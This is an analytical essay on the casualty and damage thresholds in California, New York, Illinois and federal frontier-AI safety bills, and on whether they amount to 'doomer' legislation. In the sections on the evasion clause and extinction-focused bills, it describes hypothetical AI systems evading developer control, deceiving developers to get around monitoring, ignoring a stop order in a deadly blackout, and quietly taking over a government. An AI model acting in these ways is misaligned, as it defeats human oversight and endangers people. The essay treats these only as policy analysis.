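# Catastrophic-harm thresholds in frontier AI bills: do they make a bill "doomer" legislation?

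## The bills, the word "doomer" and the charge to be tested

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the United States Congress have written bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models, the kind that run ChatGPT and Claude. The bills deal with rare, severe harm and set numerical thresholds for how severe the harm must be. In California's current law and the main federal bill, a harm is severe enough if it kills or seriously injures at least 51 people, or if it does over $1 billion worth of damage to property. Opponents have taken these definitions as proof that the bills are "doomer" laws, written out of fear that AI will end humanity. Defenders say the definitions are ordinary drafting for rare disasters.

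The dispute concerns five bills:

- SB 1047, California, 2024. Scott Wiener wrote it as a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* gives the votes as 32–1 in the state Senate and 48–16 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.
- SB 53, California, 2025. Newsom signed this successor in September 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.
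- The RAISE Act, New York. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and amended it in 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, with disclosure and reporting duties similar to California's.
- SB 315, Illinois. The governor signed it in July 2026. Illinois thereby became the first state to require yearly independent audits of a developer's safeguards, starting in 2028.
- The FRONTIER Act, United States Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925.

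The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as its first sponsors. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes. Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress convenes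 on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists Wiener among the newly elected members of the House.

### Two kinds of threshold

In these laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to train one. The 10^26 figure is a coverage threshold, which determines the models and companies the law applies to. Lawmakers usually add financial thresholds so that the heavier duties apply only to big companies. California's SB 53 puts its publication duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has one tier for developers with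 more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a higher tier that raises those figures to $5 billion and $10 billion.

A harm threshold is the number of casualties or the amount of damage at which a statute counts a harm as critical or catastrophic. SB 1047 and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 use the term "critical harm". SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act instead use "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale.

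The bills' harm thresholds are easy to confuse with their revenue and spending thresholds because the same dollar amounts appear in both. The $500 million figure is an amount of damage in SB 1047 and a company's revenue in SB 53. The FRONTIER Act uses $1 billion for both property damage and development spending. The Act would also let a new under secretary of commerce raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could change the harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage.

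Critics of SB 1047 spent much of their effort on the coverage threshold. The bill's figure of 10^26 operations is a total for the whole of training, but in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published with its partner Anjney Midha, the interviewer mistook it for operations per second and claimed that a 1990s Apple Macintosh G4 would have counted as a national security threat under the bill. A G4 managed roughly a billion operations a second and would have needed about three billion years to reach the threshold. Midha made a better objection, that any fixed figure will become outdated as improved methods let models trained with far less computing match today's largest ones. His objection concerns who the law should cover and has no bearing on whether 50 deaths is a sensible place to draw a line.

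### What "doomer" means

A tail risk is the risk of a rare but severe event, such as a dam failure or a large chemical explosion. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Very few tail risks are existential. An explosion that killed 60 people would pass a threshold of 50 deaths but would not threaten humanity's survival or prospects.

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative word for someone who expects AI to destroy or disempower humanity. Goldman (2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*) describes doomers as pessimists who want guardrails against AI's alleged existential risk. She contrasts them with "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible because they expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms. She adds that many people who wanted regulation were concerned about bias, privacy or jobs, so the fight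 over SB 1047 only superficially resembled a clash between these two camps.

The doomer charge is that a bill rests on belief in AI-caused extinction and that legislators should reject it for that reason. Someone can accept that the bill came from that belief and still think it doesn't follow that legislators should reject it.

### Who made the charge, and from what

Nearly all the well-known statements of the charge date from 2024 and concern SB 1047. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, set the pattern in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen's blog published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. "Near as I can tell", Ball wrote, the bill's purpose was to satisfy a small group of people who see the wide diffusion of AI as an existential risk. As evidence, he cited the bill's references to models that break the law on their own and cause "tens of millions in damage",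 and to model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that "escape" from data centers. He called this "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law".

Ball found the scenarios more far-fetched than the sum of money. He also cited a lower sum than later descriptions of the bill did. Ars Technica's report of July 2024, which Slashdot's *From Sci-Fi To State Law* reproduces at length, gives the threshold as "mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage". SB 1047 did not specify how many deaths or injuries counted as mass casualties. The figure of 50 people comes from later laws, so none of the 2024 critics can have had it in mind.

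Ars Technica's article likens parts of the bill's definition of critical harm to science fiction in two places. After the words on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it adds "(hello, Skynet?)", a reference to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. It later describes a model acting without a user's request and with little human supervision as a "straight-out-of-science-fiction eventuality". According to Slashdot, two critics in the article, the tech policy writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt and the AI entrepreneur Daniel Jeffries, argued that the bill was based on science fiction fears. Jeffries told Goldman that he wanted laws on particular uses, such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars, or the cloning of "your mom's voice to scam you out of five grand".

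Midha made a strong and a weak version of the same complaint in one interview. He said that legislators had become absorbed in "entirely non-existent concerns", but also that models going rogue to make weapons of mass destruction, or turning into Skynet, was "highly unlikely". A law against something that cannot happen is pointless, but whether a law against something highly unlikely is worthwhile depends on how bad the event would be and how burdensome the law is. Midha did not make that comparison. He called the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical" and moved on to the burden on startups.

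Other critics judged the bill by the people behind it. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article in the magazine Reason, traced it to a movement driven by "the doomsday prediction that sufficiently advanced AI could lead to human extinction". The article names the movement's wealthy donors and singles out the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It never quotes the bill's definition of harm, so its account of the donors is not evidence about the threshold. It also quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who said it "almost seems like science fiction to see an actual bill like this". Stanley was surprised that the bill existed, and he favored a narrower one aimed at "specific near-term harms".

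Brian Chau was blunter. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he attributed SB 1047 to "the baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires". He claimed that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had "implied far more carefully" the same thing in a letter about the bill. In the milder lines he quotes, Lofgren wrote that there was "little evidentiary basis for the bill", that it used "arbitrary thresholds not backed in science", and that catastrophic risk was a matter for the federal government. She does not specify in these lines whether she means the harm figures or the computing figures, and she does not mention anyone's belief in extinction. Her complaint about evidence does not depend on whether the bill's supporters are pessimists.

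Many opponents of these bills did not make the "doomer" charge. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for example, objected that SB 1047 would "stifle innovation" and "shackle open-source development", meaning the free release of models for others to download and modify (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Refuting the charge would not answer objections like hers.

Objections to the later bills have mostly relied on other arguments. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues for a single federal standard because of the cost of many different state laws. It estimates that the federal government would save about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. When Utah took up a Republican's frontier-model bill in February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill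 and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither phrase refers to doom. The closest recent parallel to the 2024 language came from President Trump, who on September 14, 2026 called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* He was responding to the heads of AI companies who had asked for slower development, and his remark was not about the wording of any bill.

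One likely reason for the change is the companies' involvement in the newer laws. Rebecca Kern, a policy reporter, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation, and that a federal bill on the same model would therefore meet less resistance from industry. A law is harder to portray as the work of a doomsday sect when the largest developers have negotiated its terms. But the definitions at issue are still there, so anyone who found the 2024 argument convincing can still make it. The FRONTIER Act would also attach a new power to those definitions, allowing the secretary of commerce to suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk".

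### Four claims that can be checked

Taken apart, the charge contains four claims about the bills themselves. Each calls for a different kind of evidence.

1. *The number presupposes apocalypse.* On this view nobody would write a threshold of this size without the end of the world in mind. Critics more often imply this than argue it. To test it, one sets 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage beside the disasters that already happen and sees how large a harm the figures describe.
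2. *The scenarios are fiction.* This was the main complaint of Ball, Midha and Ars Technica. The definitions list several routes to disaster, including help with a chemical weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. The routes need separate checks, because one may be well documented while another is conjecture.
3. *The probability is too low, or too uncertain, to legislate on.* Midha's "highly unlikely" and Lofgren's "little evidentiary basis" belong here. An event can be perfectly possible and still too improbable to justify a law. Evidence alone cannot decide this, since one also needs a view on how likely a catastrophe should be before the law acts.
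4. *The threshold triggers burdens that only a belief in doom could justify.* A trigger is the legal consequence that follows when a harm meets the threshold or is at risk of meeting it. A duty to publish a safety plan needs only a modest worry behind it, whereas a ban on development would need a grave one. Ball believed that SB 1047 forced developers to "guarantee" their models' safety on pain of perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) disputes readings of that sort and points to a version of the text that asked for "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not demand certainty.

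These claims can be true or false separately. A threshold could be modest and still trigger absurd penalties. If the scenarios turned out to be fiction, the bills would be a waste of effort whatever their authors believed about extinction. The claim about burdens probably matters most to the charge, because it is the only one that connects a bill's text to the strength of the fear behind it.

### The drafters' beliefs

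A fifth claim is that the people who drafted the bills fear extinction. Critics are right that people worried about extinction helped to bring SB 1047 about. In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it, while its "author" is the legislator who carries it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. The Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction Reason quoted. Goldman reports that the center took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk.

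The other supporters fit the description less easily. Goldman describes Encode Justice as a youth movement for "safe and equitable AI". Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, basic safety bill". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the bill focused on national security, particularly protecting critical infrastructure. A skeptic may be right to discount that as salesmanship, since an advocate who fears extinction has good reason to give voters a more familiar argument. But the skeptic would then be relying on what Hendrycks has said elsewhere rather than on the bill.

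A bill's definition of harm cannot settle whether it is "doomer" legislation, because people with different fears can support the same definition. Suppose one legislator expects AI to wipe out humanity within twenty years and wants the law to cover smaller disasters that might come first. Another has never thought about extinction and worries about a terrorist group with a nerve agent. A third wants to keep hackers out of the power grid. All three could vote for a clause about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The wording of a bill is evidence of a motive only to the extent that people without that motive would have been less likely to write it.

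The opening of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk matches the one in SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The bill's lead sponsor is a Republican whose stated aims are to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead in AI (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, also wants Obernolte's legislation to pass. Saxena says Liccardo is most concerned about catastrophic risk, which for him covers both cyberattacks and AI systems working towards goals that the people running them never meant them to have. The same definition serves both concerns.

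A critic could reply that Obernolte only borrowed a text that fearful people wrote first. He may have, but the text is still useful to someone with other reasons for wanting it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill aimed at AI takeover itself. It would permanently ban "superintelligence", which their summary, as quoted by WLRN, defines partly by the ability to dominate humans. The five bills with harm thresholds, by contrast, let companies build frontier models, subject to conditions.

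The drafters' beliefs do matter in one respect, because people who expect the worst may press officials to interpret a vague statute broadly. SB 1047 had a vague clause covering "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to those it listed. A reader who distrusts the bill's sponsors has good reason to examine how broadly that clause could be applied.

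## Reading the harm definition clause by clause

SB 53 is the text to read first because the Illinois law, New York's amended law and the FRONTIER Act all follow its definition closely. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's activities will contribute to a harm specified in five parts: a casualty or dollar threshold, a single incident, a list of things the model must have done, a causal link to the developer, and a set of exclusions.

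### The number and the single incident

The harm must meet one of two thresholds. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion. The first is met at 51 people, none of whom has to die. Deaths and injuries presumably add together, so a gas release that killed six people and left 45 with serious lung damage would qualify, but the Act has no explicit rule for adding them and no definition of "serious injury". Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen cryptocurrency and erased databases count as well as burned buildings.

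The harm must also arise from "a single incident". Suppose unrelated customers run ten thousand copies of a model without supervision, and each copy steals $200,000 from a different victim. The total loss is $2 billion, but no single theft comes near the threshold, and a court would probably not treat them all as one incident. Other cases are harder to judge because the Act doesn't define "incident" either. A self-copying program that shut down hospitals in twenty countries could count as one incident or twenty. SB 1047 left less room for that dispute because it covered "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

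The single-incident limit excludes most of what people complain about in AI today. Biased hiring software, lost jobs and cloned voices on the telephone cause harm gradually or to one victim at a time. Kenneth Stanley wanted a law on "specific near-term harms", but the definition covers almost none of them.

### What the model must have done

The incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

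- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (the weapons clause);
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that would, if a person did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (the unsupervised-crime clause);
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (the evasion clause).

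This requirement comes on top of the number. Written out as a formula, a harm counts only if there is

An event meets the definition only if it satisfies every condition. A single incident must harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model helping with weapons, committing a crime without supervision, or evading control. Finally, the developer must have materially contributed to the harm, and no exclusion can apply.

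Two hypothetical cases show how the parts work together, though neither harm fits the definition. In the first, a model coaches an amateur through making a nerve agent, which kills four people and injures no one else. The definition covers this kind of help, but the toll is too low. The harm would fit if the nerve agent had killed or seriously injured 60 people. In the second, an AI system that runs a chemical plant misreads a sensor, causing an explosion that kills 80 people. The toll is high enough, but the model didn't help with a weapon or commit a listed crime, and it stayed under its operators' control.

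SB 53's harm definition leaves out some plausible AI disasters that critics might expect it to cover. If a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack falls outside the unsupervised-crime clause because the hacker is supervising the model. The weapons clause doesn't cover the attack either, because hacking tools are not among the weapons it lists. The list of crimes includes murder and assault but not manslaughter.

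### The causal link and the exclusions

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the only or main cause. "Storage" could cover a company that guarded its model so poorly that criminals stole it, and "use" covers a model that the company runs only for its own staff. SB 1047 used the phrase "caused or materially enabled", which is arguably stricter because enabling a harm means making it possible, while contributing to it might only mean making it easier or worse.

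SB 53 then excludes three things from the definition. The first is risk from information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" somewhere other than a foundation model. A model that recites a dangerous passage from a public chemistry textbook therefore doesn't create a catastrophic risk under the bill. The second is "lawful activity of the federal government", so a lawful military operation that uses a frontier model is excluded however many people it kills. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires material contribution.

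SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had a similar exclusion for public information. It required the information to be accessible to "an ordinary person", a condition that SB 53 dropped, but was less strict about AI sources. It ruled out only the large models that the bill covered, so a smaller model counted as a public source. SB 53 rules out all foundation models, so a developer cannot excuse its model's weapons advice by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same advice.

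### How the wording changed from 2024 to 2026

The table sets out the versions in order. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Text | People | Damage | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as introduced and in March 2024 | "Mass casualties", for weapons only | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous conduct that would be criminal; comparably severe threats |
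| SB 1047, enrolled August 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million, except for weapons | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes with limited human oversight; other harms of "comparable severity" |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Weapons; crimes with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons; cyberattacks; serious crimes; evading control |
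| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Weapons help; unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes; evading control |
| RAISE Act, amended 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Virtually as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | As SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but not counting lost share value | As SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |

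SB 1047 changed a good deal before it reached the governor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (April 2024), describes a version based on "hazardous capability", defined as a model's capacity to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The definition included capacities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. By August the term was "critical harm", and the definition described damage that a model causes or enables rather than what it might be able to do.

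The August text was wider in one respect, because mass casualties from a cyberattack or an autonomous crime now counted even if the dollar damage was small. It was otherwise more precise, since a model had to carry out the cyberattack or give "precise instructions" for it, and the crime had to be one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would still have to decide how many people "mass casualties" meant.

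Most of the changes between SB 1047 and SB 53 narrowed the definition. California's legislators doubled the damage figure, added the single-incident limit and replaced a broad class of crimes with a short list. A model's own conduct now counts only if it has no meaningful human oversight, whereas SB 1047 also counted conduct with "limited" oversight. Legislators also dropped attacks that a human hacker directs with a model's help, and they exempted lawful federal activity. Most importantly, they removed the vague catch-all for "other grave harms", and no later version in the table restored it.

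Other changes broadened the definition. SB 53 includes the evasion clause, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm lacked, and it no longer requires a cyberattack to hit critical infrastructure. A radiological weapon that contaminated $2 billion worth of buildings but hurt nobody would fall under SB 53, whereas SB 1047's weapons clause required mass casualties. Late in the drafting, legislators also lowered the casualty figure from 100 people to 50, which moved the threshold further from extinction by including smaller disasters.

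Inflation will also widen SB 53, though very slowly, because its $1 billion figure is fixed. At 3 percent inflation, that amount would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years. SB 1047's dollar figures would have risen with consumer prices every year from 2026. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions annually, including those of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "catastrophic risk".

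Besides using a different number from California's, New York's 2025 definition had no evasion clause. It counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The 2026 amendments brought the definition into line with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to those of both other states. The statutory text supports the comparison with California. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same figures, conduct and exclusions as SB 53, and the conduct list is unchanged in the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. Governor J.B.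 Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Compared with California's SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause, which closes part of the gap for hackers who use a model as a tool. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available". Modest help could meet that description if nobody had published it, so the clause is probably wider than California's. However, the bill narrows the definition of property by excluding "the loss of value of equity". Suppose an unsupervised model hacks a large listed company and does $50 million in damage, and the company's shares then lose $2 billion in value. Under SB 53, a lawyer could argue that the shareholders' loss counts as damage to intangible property, but the FRONTIER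 Act's exclusion rules that out.

### Common misreadings

Dean Ball's "tens of millions in damage" was wrong when he wrote it. He was discussing SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the figure in that text was already $500 million, at least five times what Ball's phrase implies. The March version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed had the same figure. His other quotation is more accurate. The enrolled bill still listed the "escape of the model weights" among the safety incidents that developers would have to report, although an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

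The mistake about the sum doesn't support the doomer charge. A threshold of tens of millions would have made SB 1047 seem to cover fairly ordinary accidents, and the obvious complaint would have been that it reached too far. Correcting the figure weakens that complaint but doesn't affect Ball's objection to the scenarios.

A more consequential error is to treat the listed conduct as an alternative to the threshold for casualties or losses. Under the statute, the casualties or losses must arise from an incident that involves the listed conduct, and unsupervised conduct must also be a cyberattack or one of four crimes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a note for the law firm's clients, describes catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, "provide 'expert-level'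 assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, or "engage in conduct without meaningful human oversight". Listed this way, these look like separate ways to qualify, which would mean that an AI agent sorting email unsupervised overnight poses a catastrophic risk.

Calling the threshold "fifty deaths" makes it sound higher than it is, because an incident with one death and 50 serious injuries would also meet it. Calling it "50 injuries" makes it sound lower, because that leaves out the word "serious". Paraphrases of the conduct list can also be inaccurate. Davis Wright Tremaine include fraud among the crimes in the Illinois law, but the word isn't in the text. The closest term is "theft by false pretense", meaning theft by lying to the victim. The difference could matter for deceptions in which nobody takes any property.

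Coverage thresholds are easy to confuse with harm thresholds, and they can also be misreported. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that SB 315 applies to models "that generate more than $500 million in annual revenue". The revenue test applies to the developer and its affiliates, not the model, so a new model that has earned nothing can still fall under the law's heavier duties if a large company made it.

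The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* is a different bill from the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act that Pritzker signed, despite the similar title. It sets its harm threshold at 100 or more people. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly uses the term "critical risk", sets the threshold at more than 100 people, and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and non-trivial" rather than foreseeable and material. State legislators evidently reuse a few formulas and vary the numbers.

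### Laws and bills that name extinction

Legislators who want to address human extinction can name it in a bill, as Congress did in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored the Act, which became law as part of that year's defense authorization act. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It separately defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. Neither definition includes a number of casualties. The Act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and threats from emerging technologies among the dangers for the government to assess.

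The 2022 Act requires very little of anyone outside government. It directs the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks and plan for them. Since a planning law with support from both parties can refer openly to extinction, even an explicit reference would not show that a bill is extreme.

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would ban artificial superintelligence and explicitly addresses fears of AI takeover. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the U.S. government. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*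 (2026), says the definition covers the "destruction or disempowerment of humanity". In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reproduced in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders called AI "an existential threat to humanity".

Sanders told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. His earlier bill from March (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards, used similar language. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes provisions that refer to "existential risks" and "the future of humanity".

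The sponsors' descriptions of the superintelligence ban include no threshold of casualties or dollars, and the ban would not depend on a foreseeable incident. It would outlaw a system based on its capabilities. Under SB 53, even a model that exceeds human performance at everything poses no catastrophic risk unless it creates a material risk of a listed disaster.

The two definitions also treat a bloodless takeover differently. Suppose an AI system gradually gained control of a government without injuring anyone or destroying any property. Humanity might permanently lose its prospects, an outcome that the term "existential risk" covers. Sanders and Casar's definition clearly covers that system, but SB 53's does not count disempowerment as a harm. The takeover would meet SB 53's definition only if it involved an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

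### The evasion clause and the finding on loss of control

A critic can still reasonably argue that existential concern shaped the AI definitions. The evasion clause is the best evidence. Most accounts of how AI might destroy humanity center on a model that escapes its makers' control, and the clause applies even when no weapon or crime is involved. In SB 53's introductory findings, the legislature also records a concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and it names hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" as examples. The Act's list of reportable incidents includes a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring. The casualty threshold of more than 50 people has no upper limit, so human extinction would also meet it.

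The point about the number is weak evidence, because any law against killing people also covers killing everyone on Earth, and nobody infers from a murder statute that its drafters expected that to happen.

Without the evasion clause, the definition would still cover a model that set out to kill people on its own. That would be murder if a human did it, so the unsupervised-crime clause applies, as it does to any cyberattacks along the way. The definition would no longer cover harm that involves neither a crime nor a weapon. For example, an agent maintaining a power network might ignore an order to stop and keep switching off circuits to finish its task, and 60 people might die in the blackout. The evasion clause adds coverage mainly in cases like this one, which resemble industrial accidents. It also covers evading the control of a "user", who may be an ordinary customer whose software has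 stopped obeying instructions.

This test shows what the clause does, but its drafters may have had something grander in mind. The Act defines neither "evading" nor "control". "Evading" is an odd word for a malfunction, because it suggests that the model is trying to get away from someone. A critic who thinks the idea of a model doing that is fantasy can fairly say that SB 53 treats it as a real possibility. The findings also partly support the critic. They record that "there is concern", but they impose no duties, appear to class loss of control as a malfunction, and do not mention human extinction or disempowerment.

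The harm definition that critics attacked in 2024 largely lacked the language that best supports their reading. SB 1047's list of critical harms had no evasion clause. Its legislative findings warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks if AI were "not properly subject to human controls", a milder warning than the one in SB 53. The bill's references to escaping weights and to models acting without a user's request were in its definition of a safety incident. California later added evasion to the harm definition in SB 53, and Illinois and New York copied it.

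The Illinois law has the evasion clause but opens without legislative findings. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, includes the loss-of-control finding and combines SB 53's definition with rules on chatbots that harm minors. California's SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the federal text in the U.S. House of Representatives counts any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt.

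## Measuring how large a harm the numbers describe

In 2025 the United States had 23 weather disasters that each did at least $1 billion in damage. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters in 2025* (2026) puts their direct cost at about $115 billion and the deaths at 276. Only 2023 and 2024 had more such disasters, with 28 and 27. Losses as large as SB 53's damage figure therefore occur about twice a month in one country from weather alone, so a legislator could write that figure into a bill without picturing the end of the world.

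None of the disasters in this comparison involved a frontier model, so none would count under the AI bills. The comparison covers only the bills' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

### Weather disasters

The federal weather agency, NOAA, used a $1 billion cut-off to track disasters long before any of these bills existed. The Trump administration discontinued NOAA's database of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025, according to E&E News' *Billion-dollar disasters hit near-record in 2025*. The nonprofit Climate Central now maintains the record with NOAA's method and its former lead scientist. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* counts 431 disasters between 1980 and March 2026. They have averaged nine a year since 1980, at a combined annual cost of $67.6 billion, according to Grist's *In 2025, America suffered a billion-dollar disaster every 10 days* (2026).

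Most of these disasters kill far fewer than 50 people. The average in 2025 was 12 deaths. Climate Central's *2025 in review* (2026) puts the cost of that January's Los Angeles wildfires at $61.2 billion, about 61 times SB 53's damage figure. The fires killed more than two dozen people. A tornado outbreak in March killed 43 people and cost $11 billion, according to ABC 17 News. Neither disaster passed the casualty figure on deaths alone, though eight serious injuries would have put the tornado outbreak past it. In 2024, a deadlier year, NOAA recorded 568 deaths in 27 disasters (The Independent), an average of 21 each.

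Weather disasters reach the damage figure much more easily than the casualty figure, while plane crashes reach the casualty figure more easily. The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and destroyed two aircraft worth far less than $1 billion.

NOAA's figures for weather disasters slightly overstate physical damage because they include some business interruption. A disaster recorded at $1.1 billion might therefore fall below SB 53's threshold. But the average disaster in 2025 cost $5 billion, or $2.4 billion without the Los Angeles fires, so most were probably well above the threshold.

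### Cyberattacks and outages

It is harder to tell which cyber losses count, since much of the cost is income that businesses lose while their computers are down. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property", tangible or intangible, and has no rule on lost income. A company could argue that its expected profits are intangible property, but the more natural reading is probably that wiped data and stolen money count and lost sales don't.

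The wording may once have been broader. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its hearing that September, gives the current wording in one place and "damage to rights in money or property" in another. The second phrase is apparently left over from an earlier draft, and lost income fits it more easily. SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks referred to "damage" without mentioning property, so it was more open to claims for lost income.

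SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both explicitly exclude lost share value from property damage. The FRONTIER Act does this in its definition of property. SB 53 does it in a separate section near the end of the chapter, not in its definition of catastrophic risk. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, provides that "loss of value of equity" is not damage to property. A reader who looks only at the two definitions would wrongly conclude that only the federal bill has this exclusion.

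These rules matter for four well-known cases.

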